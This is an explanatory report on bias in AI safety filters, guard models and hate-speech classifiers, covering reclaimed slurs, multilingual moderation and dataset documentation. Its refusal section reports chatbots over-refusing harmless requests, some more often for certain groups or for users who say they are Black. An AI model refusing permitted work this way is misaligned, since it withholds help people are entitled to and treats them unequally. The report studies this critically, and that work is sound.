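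The researchers also examined about 11,000 pictures in which Amazon's face recognition software had found exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, which means the female share fell only slightly, from about 41% to 38%. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect toxicity.

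Some results don't fit a simple pattern of exclusion. Faces that CLIP placed closest to reference photos of Black people passed the filter most often, and those closest to photos of Asian people least often. Software inferred all these groups, and it makes mistakes. Some groups' pictures may also come from websites with worse captions, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more of them.

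The preference for English probably arises because OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with English captions. Hong and colleagues suggest more generally that the filter may favour whatever resembles CLIP's training data. They could not test this because OpenAI has not released that data.

### When filtered models become moderators

Developers have used CLIP-filtered datasets to train new versions of CLIP, which can then filter the next dataset. Text models could form a similar loop. Suppose a filter removes many harmless pages in AAE, and a language model trained on the remaining pages understands the dialect less well. A developer turns that model into a guard model, or has it label comments, and it marks harmless AAE as toxic. The developer then trains the next filter on those labels, and that filter removes even more AAE.

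Parts of this loop already exist. Llama 3 produced the ratings used to train the classifier that selected FineWeb-Edu's text, and many developers use language models to label their safety data. But the loop would not necessarily make the bias grow, because each new corpus can start from a fresh copy of the web, so deletions do not automatically accumulate. The bias grows only if a model trained on filtered text is more biased against a group than the previous filter was. This may not happen, because filters remove hateful pages as well as harmless ones, and a model may lose bad associations with a word as well as good ones. The labelled examples used to turn a language model into a guard model could also outweigh what it learned from web pages.

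No published study appears to have measured the whole loop. The closest result comes from Longpre and colleagues who, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier, found that removing toxic text from the training corpus made language models worse at recognising toxicity. This supports one part of the loop, but it concerns toxicity detection overall, not errors on particular groups. Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on text like C4 would perform poorly on writing by and about minorities, but they did not train any models to test this.

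A proper test would train two language models on corpora that differ only in their filter, turn both into guard models with the same examples, and compare their error rates for each group. Each guard model would then filter a new crawl for another round. The first step is feasible, at least for small models, because Dolma's developers already trained 1.2-billion-parameter models to compare filter settings. They tested those models on general benchmarks but could also have tested them on moderation.

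## Language-model moderators and reclaimed slurs

A blocklist can't distinguish a slur shouted at a gay man from the same word used between gay friends. Guard models should in principle do better, because they are built on language models that can take the rest of the sentence into account. Reclaimed slurs, which members of an insulted group use to express pride or closeness, are a good test of whether guard models do better in practice.

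### HateCheck and four older systems

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases for hate speech detectors. The researchers wrote each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible, so "I hate immigrants" became "I love immigrants". A detector that reacts mainly to the word "immigrants" will get one of the two wrong.

The harmless cases include 81 with reclaimed slurs, such as a boast about being the freshest person in the room. Five annotators judged each case, and the researchers dropped any case where fewer than four agreed with the intended label, so the remaining cases should be easy for a person to judge.

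The researchers tested two BERT models, trained on the Davidson and Founta Twitter datasets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows how many of the harmless cases each system judged correctly. The "f-word" here and below is an anti-gay slur. (Perspective's figure for "queer" follows from its other results.)

| Reclaimed slur | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
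|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-word ending in "-a" (19 cases) | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two forms of the f-word (32 cases) | 0% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| "Queer" (15 cases) | 0% | 73.3% | 80.0% | 0% |
| "Bitch" (15 cases) | 100% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 100% |
| All 81 cases | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |

All four systems flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. Perspective flagged 72% of the reclaimed slurs and 66% of the hateful ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the hateful cases cover slurs against more groups, and some of those slurs are probably rarer. Still, it suggests that the word affected the result more than the way the speaker used it.

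The two BERT models had the same design, yet one got 17 of the 19 n-word cases right and the other got none. Their training labels probably explain the difference. Röttger and colleagues counted the Davidson dataset's "offensive" label as not hateful. A model trained on those labels could learn that the n-word is rude but not hateful, without learning anything about reclamation. Röttger and colleagues caution that their tests give only indirect evidence about causes, since a system might also fail because of its design.

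These results are for English only. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) left out reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalents.

### Policies and training examples

Older classifiers learn what counts as harmful only from labelled examples, but a guard model can also read a written policy each time it checks a text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's first guard model. The model's prompt contains a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category. The probability of the first word serves as a score, so an operator can still set a threshold.

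The researchers trained the model to follow whatever policy it received. In some training examples, they deleted the category on criminal planning from the policy and changed the label for requests such as help with arson to "safe".

Llama Guard's training data was built from the opening messages in an Anthropic dataset in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. A Llama model wrote new replies, and an in-house team labelled both the messages and the replies. This produced 13,997 examples, all in English, and three quarters of them were used for training. People trying to provoke a chatbot have little reason to use a slur affectionately, so the data probably contains few reclaimed slurs. Llama Guard's policy wouldn't have helped either, because it forbids statements that "contain slurs".

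WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, depends more on machine-written text. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) report in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* that WildGuard's dataset, WildGuardMix, is 87% synthetic. Another 11% comes from real conversations with chatbots, and annotators wrote the remaining 2%.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared the policies of four moderation models to see how each might apply to reclaimed slurs.

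| Model | Policy on hate | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Forbids demeaning or dehumanising people for traits such as race | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a category |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Forbids hate speech, including racial slurs, but allows positive references to a protected group | Probability that the text breaks the policy |
| WildGuard | Lists toxic language and hate speech as a category, without a definition | Yes or no for a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal |
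| Omni-moderation (OpenAI) | Covers content that expresses, incites or promotes hate or harassment | A score for each category |

Llama Guard 3's policy should allow a reclaimed slur in an affectionate greeting, since the greeting doesn't demean anybody. ShieldGemma's policy is ambiguous here, because the greeting contains a racial slur but refers to the group positively.

### 300 posts and nine systems

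Chance and Chang tested these four models on 300 texts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word ("bitch"), 100 for each. They also tested four general-purpose models from the same families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and WildLlama) and used Perspective as an older baseline.

The texts and their ratings came from an earlier study by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They recruited Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women through networks for AI researchers such as Queer in AI, and 21 people completed the task. At least five members of the relevant community rated each text. The raters assumed that the writer belonged to their community and decided whether the slur expressed pride, closeness or neither. Chance and Chang counted pride and closeness as "reclaimed" and neither as "derogatory", then labelled each text by majority. About 59% of the texts were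 labelled reclaimed.

To compare the systems with the raters, they calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A system that labeled every text derogatory would agree with the raters 41% of the time, but chance agreement would also be 41%, so its kappa would be 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

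Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Only GPT-4o and omni-moderation were more accurate than a system that labeled every text as reclaimed, and only when the prompt included extra definitions. The moderation models did not consistently do better or worse than the general-purpose ones, and Perspective ranked near the bottom.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed text as a harmful request. Its 37% accuracy implies that it also flagged about nine in ten of the derogatory texts, so the few texts it didn't flag were all derogatory. Its developers built it to check conversations with chatbots, and a social media post isn't a request, so these results don't show that WildGuard fails at its intended job. But a platform that used it to moderate posts would remove a lot of harmless speech.

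Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word at high rates. It usually classified the flagged texts as "hate", whether they were reclaimed or derogatory, even though its hate policy covers only speech that demeans or dehumanises.

### Disagreement about the n-word

The systems agreed with the raters most on the b-word and least on the n-word. For the n-word, nearly every kappa was negative, and the highest was Llama 3.1's 0.04. These results show that the systems were almost useless for telling the two kinds of text apart. They are not a clear sign that the systems did worse than guessing, because with only 100 texts per slur, chance could easily move a kappa by 0.2 in either direction.

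The raters also disagreed most about the n-word. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than random. Alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. When raters agree so little, replacing one of them could change the majority label, and no model can reliably match such labels. Some of the poor results on the n-word may therefore come from the labels, but the labels can't explain why WildGuard flagged almost everything.

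The data have other weaknesses. Raters assumed that the author belonged to the group, but the guard models saw only the text, and the same words from an outsider might well be hateful. A text that only quoted a slur could also count as derogatory, because there was no separate label for "neither". Of the 300 texts, 141 came from DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote partly to fool hate speech detectors, so these texts may be harder to classify than ordinary posts.

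The general-purpose models came out in 2024, and newer ones may do better. Chance and Chang say their results can't establish why systems did worst on the n-word. They mention training data, rating practices and differences in how reclaimed language appears online as possible causes. The friendly use of "bitch" is common well beyond one community, so models may have been trained on more examples of it.

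Researchers could test part of this explanation because WildGuardMix is public. They could count the reclaimed slurs in it, as Dixon and colleagues counted comments containing "gay", then add more examples of reclaimed slurs and retrain the model.

### Adding a definition to the prompt

Changing a written policy costs a platform much less than retraining a classifier. To test whether a policy change would help, Chance and Chang gave GPT-4o, omni-moderation, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and WildLlama a second prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group.

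The new prompt improved the F1 scores of the first three models and lowered those of the other two. (OpenAI's moderation service normally returns scores rather than written answers, so its labels may really have come from GPT-4o, on which it is built.)

The explanations suggest that the models repeated the definitions' wording without getting much better at applying the definitions. Words from the prompt such as "pride" and "camaraderie" became common in explanations of "reclaimed" labels, while "reclamatory", also from the prompt, became one of the most common terms in explanations of "derogatory" labels.

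Part of the difference may come from how often each model labeled texts as reclaimed before the change. Gemma 2 seems to have done so rarely. Because 59% of the texts are reclaimed, telling such a model to assume a friendly author will correct many errors, even if the model gets no better at distinguishing reclaimed texts from the rest.

The longer prompt seems to have confused WildLlama. Its accuracy at choosing among eight contexts, such as sarcasm or quotation, fell from 28% to 5% because it kept choosing the same three. Random guessing would have scored 12.5%.

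Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed texts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average probability of a violation that it assigned fell for both kinds of text, by 0.13 for reclaimed ones and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

Suppose a reclaimed text had scored 0.58 and a derogatory one 0.54, so that a threshold of 0.5 flagged both. After average reductions they would score 0.45 and 0.48, and neither would be flagged. The new sentence therefore worked much like a higher threshold, reducing false positives at the risk of missing more abuse.

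The F1 score doesn't reflect this drawback because most of the texts used slurs in a reclaimed way. A system that approved all 300 texts would score about 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma even after the change.

The effect also varied by slur. For the n-word, scores fell by almost the same amount for reclaimed texts (0.15) as for derogatory ones (0.13). For the b-word, they fell slightly more for derogatory texts. The overall averages imply that the drop was much more concentrated in reclaimed texts for the f-word, so ShieldGemma may have made some progress there.

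Chance and Chang describe Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard as impossible to steer in this way. That is surprising for Llama Guard 3, since Inan and colleagues designed the first Llama Guard to accept new policies. On OpenAI's test set, giving that first version OpenAI's categories raised its average precision from 0.837 to 0.847, and adding descriptions and a few examples raised it to 0.872. The gains are small, but they suggest that a platform could at least try rewriting the policy.

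More specific instructions may work better than a definition. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) had one language model study another's mistakes on 240 to 480 labelled examples and write rules to correct them. The moderating model checks exceptions before violations, and every rule states when it doesn't apply. The method tests each rule on examples that the original policy already handled correctly, because a rule can cause more errors than it fixes.

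These rules reduced false positives on protected groups by up to 24.1 percentage points when added to the original policy. Badhe and Tiwari used general hate speech datasets and a set of contract terms, so they didn't show that the method works for reclaimed slurs. Any mistakes in the labels would also carry over into the rules.

### Results on other kinds of text

A guard model that does well on one kind of text may do badly on another. Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service on three sets of messages.

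| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 0.847 | 0.856 |
| ToxicChat (real conversations with chatbots) | 0.626 | 0.588 |

The figures are average precision, so the lower scores on ToxicChat may partly reflect a lower base rate. Each company's model outperformed the other company's model on the test its own company built. A developer who reports only results on in-house data could easily make a model look better than it is.

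*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines twelve English datasets of stereotypes, assumptions about gender and jobs, and hate speech. It tests Llama Guard 3 among other models and reports that guard models miss subtle social biases. They may miss some of these because of the policy they apply rather than poor understanding. For example, the benchmark counts a text asserting that Arabs are rich as biased, but this stereotype doesn't obviously demean or dehumanise anyone.

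### When a chatbot refuses

Chatbots can also treat groups unequally when they refuse requests. Unlike a classifier's flag, a refusal is part of the chatbot's answer, so the user sees it immediately. The operator usually has no threshold to adjust. A refusal can also be partial, as when a chatbot writes what the user wanted but adds a warning, so researchers need people or another model to decide which answers count as refusals.

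Khorramrouz and Levy tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B on 800 requests for harmful text about a group, changing only the group in each request. On average, the chatbots refused most often when the request targeted transgender people, Mexicans, Jews or Muslims, and less often when it targeted men, Americans or Taoists. GPT-4o, however, showed no significant differences by gender. Because every request was harmful, the groups with lower refusal rates were less protected.

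The same sensitivity can also lead models to refuse harmless requests. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, a small Llama 3.1 model refused 16.3% of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people, about twice its average for harmless prompts in that test.

Refusing more often doesn't reliably make a chatbot safer. Across the 21 models in that audit, how often a model refused harmless prompts barely correlated with how often it gave harmful answers. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark but gave harmful answers to 12% of the harmful ones.

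The audit used two language models as judges. They agreed almost perfectly on whether chatbots had refused harmless prompts, but only weakly on which answers were harmful. The audit's evidence of unnecessary refusals is therefore stronger than its evidence that chatbots protect disabled people less well. The audit suggests that safety training data contains too few examples of attacks on disabled people, but it didn't examine that data.

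A user's stated identity may also affect whether a model refuses. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to respond to unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when users said they were Black than when they said they were white, while Qwen 3 never refused.

Haq and Saldías also found far fewer refusals when the instructions were in African American English and didn't state the user's race. But standard English instructions that didn't state the user's race led to similarly few refusals, so the dialect probably wasn't the reason.

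Only 38 of Gemma 3's 1,743 refusals were explicit. Nearly all the others avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, which is reasonable when the prompt is half a sentence. Confusion may explain these answers better than a safety rule does, but Gemma 3 still gave them more often to users who said they were Black.

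## Guard models across languages

Most safety examples for chatbots are in English. Developers who want a guard model for other languages usually machine-translate those examples and reuse the English labels. This quickly produces a large dataset, but its insults, jokes and threats still come from English speakers or from language models writing in English.

### Translated examples

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model for 17 languages. Of the model's 1.91 million training examples, 1.47 million come from machine translations of WildGuardMix, the mostly synthetic English dataset used to train WildGuard. The rest are real conversations between people and chatbots in various languages.

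A translated example could go from first draft to final label without a person reading it. Language models wrote most of the English text and sorted it into categories of harm. Software then translated the text in pieces, and the labels stayed the same.

People checked 50 examples in each language other than English. They gave the translations an average score of 81 out of 100, and nearly always gave a translation the same safety label as the original. But the same people judged both versions, so matching labels are unsurprising. Raters had to be fluent in the language, but not native speakers. Only 10 of the 191 raters described themselves as Asian, so native speakers probably did only part of the checking in Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

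Kumar and colleagues also tested how much the translations contributed. A version of PolyGuard trained only on translations had an average F1 score of 85.0 on PolyGuard's own test and 74.6 on other multilingual benchmarks. A version trained only on the real conversations, with less than a third as much data, scored 64.7 on PolyGuard's test and the same 74.6 on the other benchmarks. PolyGuard's test favours the first version because both the test and that version's training data were translated from WildGuardMix. A developer who used only that test would wrongly conclude that real conversations were a poor substitute for translations.

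Qwen (2025), Alibaba's AI team, reports that its Qwen3Guard models support 119 languages and dialects. Chinese and English make up 49% of the 1.19 million training examples, and eleven other languages make up 47%. The remaining languages together make up less than 5%, or about 55,000 examples. Qwen translated its data into only 15 additional languages, so most of the 119 probably have few safety examples or none. In those languages, Qwen3Guard must rely on what its underlying language model learned from general text.

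Qwen3Guard labels text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and each operator decides whether to block controversial text. This choice affects some languages more than others. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts, the largest model's F1 score was 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic when controversial text counted as harmful. When only unsafe text counted, the scores fell to 74.8 and 43.5. An operator who saw only the first two scores might choose to block only unsafe text without realising how much protection Arabic speakers would lose.

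Qwen itself warns that the models may disproportionately flag content from some linguistic and cultural groups, and may miss local norms.

### What translation leaves out

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin et al., 2025) quotes a Zulu tweet that warns dark-skinned people who like "amakwerekwere" films not to go to eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban. "Amakwerekwere" is a derogatory South African word for African immigrants, but the paper's English translation loses the slur by rendering it as "foreigner". The threat also makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know about attacks on immigrants in South Africa. Translating English examples into Zulu would be very unlikely to produce such a tweet.

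Translated data also tends to keep languages apart, but many people mix two in one sentence, which is called code-switching. One of Qwen's quality checks flags mixed languages, which catches half-translated sentences but could also discard natural ones that combine Hindi and English.

Kumar and colleagues tested guard models on harmful requests in English and on versions that mixed languages. PolyGuard's F1 score fell from 94.1 to 88.6 and MD-Judge's fell from 91.2 to 50.0, while Llama Guard 3's stayed at about 80. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a set of test cases for Hindi hate speech detectors, includes six kinds of multilingual case, and every model tested did very poorly on them.

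The script can change too. Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters, whereas translation software normally writes Hindi in Devanagari.

### Discrimination and thresholds

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a test of five open systems in eleven languages, including Hindi in Latin letters. The systems were PolyGuard, a small and a large Qwen3Guard, and the toxicity classifier and keyword list described at the start. Sabadin and Harding work for Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises the company. They didn't test Tuteliq's products, but they argue for an approach the company is developing, which detects harm by behaviour rather than vocabulary. Their test didn't measure whether that approach works better.

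A system can misclassify the test's deliberately hard sentences for two reasons. It may be unable to distinguish hateful sentences from harmless ones, which Sabadin and colleagues call poor discrimination. Or it may rank the hateful sentences above the harmless ones but give scores that are too high or too low for the threshold. A developer can fix the second problem in a language by changing the threshold for that language, but no threshold can fix poor discrimination.

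To measure discrimination separately, the researchers calculated each system's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They compared it with the balanced accuracy of native speakers who had labelled the same sentences:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (FPR + FNR) / 2

A person who wrongly flags 10% of the harmless sentences and misses 20% of the hateful ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.85. For a single yes-or-no decision, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so the comparison is reasonable. The table shows the guard models' results in six of the languages.

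| Language | Small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The five systems were tested in eleven languages, and in 51 of the 55 combinations the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the standard was low because the native speakers themselves had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

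In nine of the languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the large Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. In Arabic and Hindi, these more capable models stayed close to chance, so the gap between languages widened.

Arabic makes up 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's training data and German only 3.0%, yet the large model did far better in German, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the Arabic result. The script is a plausible cause of the Hindi result. In PolyGuard's quality check, raters scored the Hindi translations highest of any language, but good translations into Devanagari may not help much with Hindi in Latin letters. The older toxicity classifier had an AUC of 0.64 in Hindi, its best result in any language, so software could classify the sentences to some extent.

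This evidence doesn't prove that translation caused the errors. A developer could test that by replacing some of the translated Arabic examples with an equal number written by native speakers, retraining the model and comparing its errors with those of the original model.

The guard models were also used outside their intended task, since developers built them to check requests to chatbots rather than posts. Each language had only about 20 sentence templates for the hateful cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

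### When a badly read language looks fairly treated

The next table shows the two error rates behind some of these results. Qwen3Guard's figures count only "unsafe" as a flag.

| Language | Large Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Large Qwen3Guard: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
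| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The large Qwen3Guard could hardly tell hateful Hindi sentences from harmless ones. It flagged 23% of the hateful sentences and 20% of the harmless ones, so flagging every fifth sentence at random would have worked almost as well. Yet it flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language tested. As with the keyword list, false positive rates alone would therefore make Hindi look like the most fairly treated language.

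Lowering the threshold for Hindi would catch more hate, but the false positive rate would rise almost as quickly. At a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the false positive and false negative rates add up to 100%, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. Over-flagging and under-protection then both result from the classifier's inability to tell hateful sentences from harmless ones, and the threshold determines which problem a language gets.

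The keyword list behaved much like this. In English, it flagged 52.7% of the harmless sentences and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones. In Arabic, where few of its entries matched, it flagged 4.3% of the harmless sentences and missed 100% of the hateful ones. Adding Arabic words would probably have made the Arabic results more like the English ones without making the list better at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. When the researchers put common words back into the English list, it missed fewer hateful sentences (45.7%) but flagged more harmless ones (70.2%).

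A classifier may also make both kinds of error more often in one language than in others. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of PolyGuard, which had its highest false positive rate and second-highest false negative rate in Arabic, out of eleven languages. The evidence that it misses hate in Arabic is good. But their calculations show that the differences between its false positive rates could be due to chance, so it isn't clear that PolyGuard over-flags Arabic more than other languages.

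### Posts from an ordinary day

Even a good result on test sentences may be a poor predictor of performance on real posts. Tonneau and colleagues found this in 2024 with *HateDay*, their random sample of tweets from a single day. The table shows Perspective's average precision, in percent, on existing research datasets, on HateCheck's test cases in each language, and on the random tweets. HateCheck has no Indonesian or Turkish cases, and Perspective doesn't officially support Turkish.

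| Language | Research datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 |
| English | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| German | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | – | 11.1 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 |
| Turkish | 31.4 | – | 6.5 |

On random tweets, the best detector for each language had a mean average precision of 23.1 across the five European languages and 9.3 across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. French and Spanish account for much of that difference, since English did no better than Arabic. Languages are also harder to compare because average precision depends on the share of tweets that are hateful. That share was 0.4% for English tweets and 1.7% for tweets from India, where Perspective scored 42.9.

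Another explanation, from Tonneau and colleagues, is that research datasets often focus on different groups from those that people attack most. Political hate was more common in the random tweets than in research datasets for two thirds of the languages and countries, and made up as much as 66% of all hate in German. Religious hate tended to be less common in the tweets than in the datasets, though in India it made up 41% of all hate, mostly against Muslims. Detectors also missed political hate disproportionately often.

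Detectors performed better where the targets of hate in the datasets resembled those in the tweets (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance. This suggests that more data of the same kind might not help much. But the comparison has only twelve points, and some are unreliable, such as the one for Kenya, where the sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

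Part of the mismatch also comes from differing definitions of hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues count "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, but many definitions don't protect political groups. If a detector were trained under one of these narrower definitions, letting that tweet through would be consistent with the definition.

They selected their detectors in August 2024, before PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard came out, so newer models may do better on real posts.

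### Datasets built by native speakers

Three newer collections rely on native speakers in different ways. For *Multilingual HateCheck*, native-speaking experts wrote test cases in ten languages. The collection has 36,582 test cases, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Muhammad and colleagues instead collected real tweets in 15 African languages and had native speakers label them. To find search words, the team contacted social media influencers, who asked their followers for insults in their own languages.

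*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) combined machine translation with local knowledge for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models translated 655 English sentence templates, and native translators corrected the translations or wrote their own. Local experts then chose common slurs and the groups to include, such as people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam. Three native speakers judged each of the 16,415 finished sentences, and 13,579 passed. The test still leaves out deliberate code-switching, such as the mixture of Tagalog and English that many Filipinos use.

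Ng and colleagues also trained nine open language models on existing collections of social media posts, with up to 5,000 posts per collection. The table gives average F1 scores calculated from their results. The Mandarin and Singlish tests come from an earlier project in Singapore.

| Language of the test | Before training | After training | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 63.7 | 71.3 | 8 of 9 |
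| Vietnamese | 76.3 | 82.1 | 9 of 9 |
| Thai | 70.2 | 72.8 | 7 of 9 |
| Indonesian | 71.4 | 69.7 | 3 of 9 |
| Mandarin | 68.5 | 63.1 | 2 of 9 |
| Singlish | 71.7 | 76.7 | 7 of 9 |

The gains in Tagalog and Vietnamese are substantial, but the losses in Indonesian and Mandarin show that local posts don't always help. Ng and colleagues suggest that the Indonesian collection contained too little hate speech and that the Mandarin one lacked the disguised spellings used in the test.

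The training data for Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, consisted of HateXplain and the Waseem–Hovy tweets, neither of which was collected to represent Singapore. Singlish scores still rose by five points, so some of the gains elsewhere may come from training on hate speech in general rather than from local knowledge. A comparison with models trained on translated English posts would have helped to separate these two effects.

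The HateDay results also hint that local data helps. On the Nigerian tweets, a detector trained on Nigerian posts had an average precision of 30.9, compared with 8.6 for Perspective. But the detector had another advantage, because the instructions for HateDay's raters drew on those used for the detector's training data. Both figures are also imprecise, since the Nigerian sample had only about 60 hateful tweets.

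### Cost and disagreement

Labeling data with native speakers takes a lot of work, especially when hateful posts are rare. Tonneau and colleagues needed 36 raters and 720,000 labels to find between 31 and 430 hateful tweets per sample. Muhammad and colleagues could not find raters for African languages on the usual crowdwork platforms, so they recruited and trained their own. Their Zulu dataset contains only 147 hateful tweets.

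Ng and colleagues tried to save money by having a language model write 19,802 more test sentences. Native speakers checked 400 of them and found that 72% met every quality requirement, compared with 83% of the sentences built from corrected translations.

Translation is much cheaper, and it probably works well enough for some harms, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, which mean much the same in Polish as in English. But *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, still reports significant gaps in moderation for medium-resource languages such as Polish, one of the 17 languages in PolyGuard. Translation is also least available for the languages with the least data. Kumar and colleagues did not extend PolyGuard to low-resource languages because they lacked good enough models for them. Chatbots' own safeguards also tend to be weaker in these languages.

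With a limited budget, it might make sense to translate examples of harms that differ little between countries, and to pay native speakers for test sets and examples of local abuse. But the three collections above cover only hate and abuse. According to Sabadin and colleagues, native-speaker datasets on scams, coercion and grooming barely exist outside a few languages.

Native speakers don't always agree with each other. In AfriHate, chance-corrected agreement between raters ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Zulu and Kinyarwanda. Several languages had only three raters in total, too few to represent millions of speakers.

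High agreement among raters can also be misleading if they all come from the same place. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Three northern raters might all label a tweet containing it as harmless, and a classifier trained on their labels could then miss the insult when someone in Lagos uses it against a northerner. If all three raters were southern, the classifier might instead flag friendly greetings between northerners.

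## Whether dataset documentation reveals the problem before deployment

A developer who knew that all three raters of a Nigerian dataset came from the north could have guessed that they might miss a southern insult. But someone has to write such facts down, and until recently there was no standard form for doing so. In 2018, three research teams proposed documents that would record where data came from or how a model performs for different groups.

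### Data statements, datasheets and model cards

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) asks the creators of a language dataset to say why they chose the texts, which variety of the language the texts are in, who wrote them and who labelled them. Later papers that use the dataset would include a summary of 60 to 100 words. Surveys of two conferences, in 2009 and 2015, had found that 33% to 81% of papers didn't even name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English in those papers.

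*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes the datasheet, a list of questions for the creators of any kind of dataset, from why they made it to who will maintain it. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a sheet describing how it behaves and what it is for. Product teams that tried early versions tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections.

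A model card describes a trained model rather than a dataset. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a document of one or two pages that includes test results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, such as older women. The table shows how the three documents cover the facts that matter most for safety classifiers.

| | Data statement | Datasheet | Model card |
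|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, number of people | Any subpopulations the dataset identifies, and their shares | Shares of groups in the training data, if the developer can't disclose more |
| Raters | Similar details, plus relevant training | Who helped collect the data, and their pay | Left to the dataset's documentation |
| Sampling | Why the creators chose these texts | Sampling strategy, and whether the sample is representative | Why the developer chose the test data |
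| Language variety | A standard language tag and a description | No specific question | No specific field |
| Results by group | None | None | Yes, with thresholds and margins of error |

Of the three, only the model card requires anyone to run a test. It is weakest on training data, because Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers may have to keep much of that information confidential.

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a sample model card for the toxicity classifier behind Perspective. The card compares the classifier's first and fifth versions on template sentences like those of Dixon and colleagues, and the first version does badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". They suggest that a card at launch might have helped Jigsaw find and reduce such biases earlier. This is plausible because the test needs only some templates and a list of terms. But some users had already run into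 the problem before the card was written, so Mitchell and colleagues knew which terms to test.

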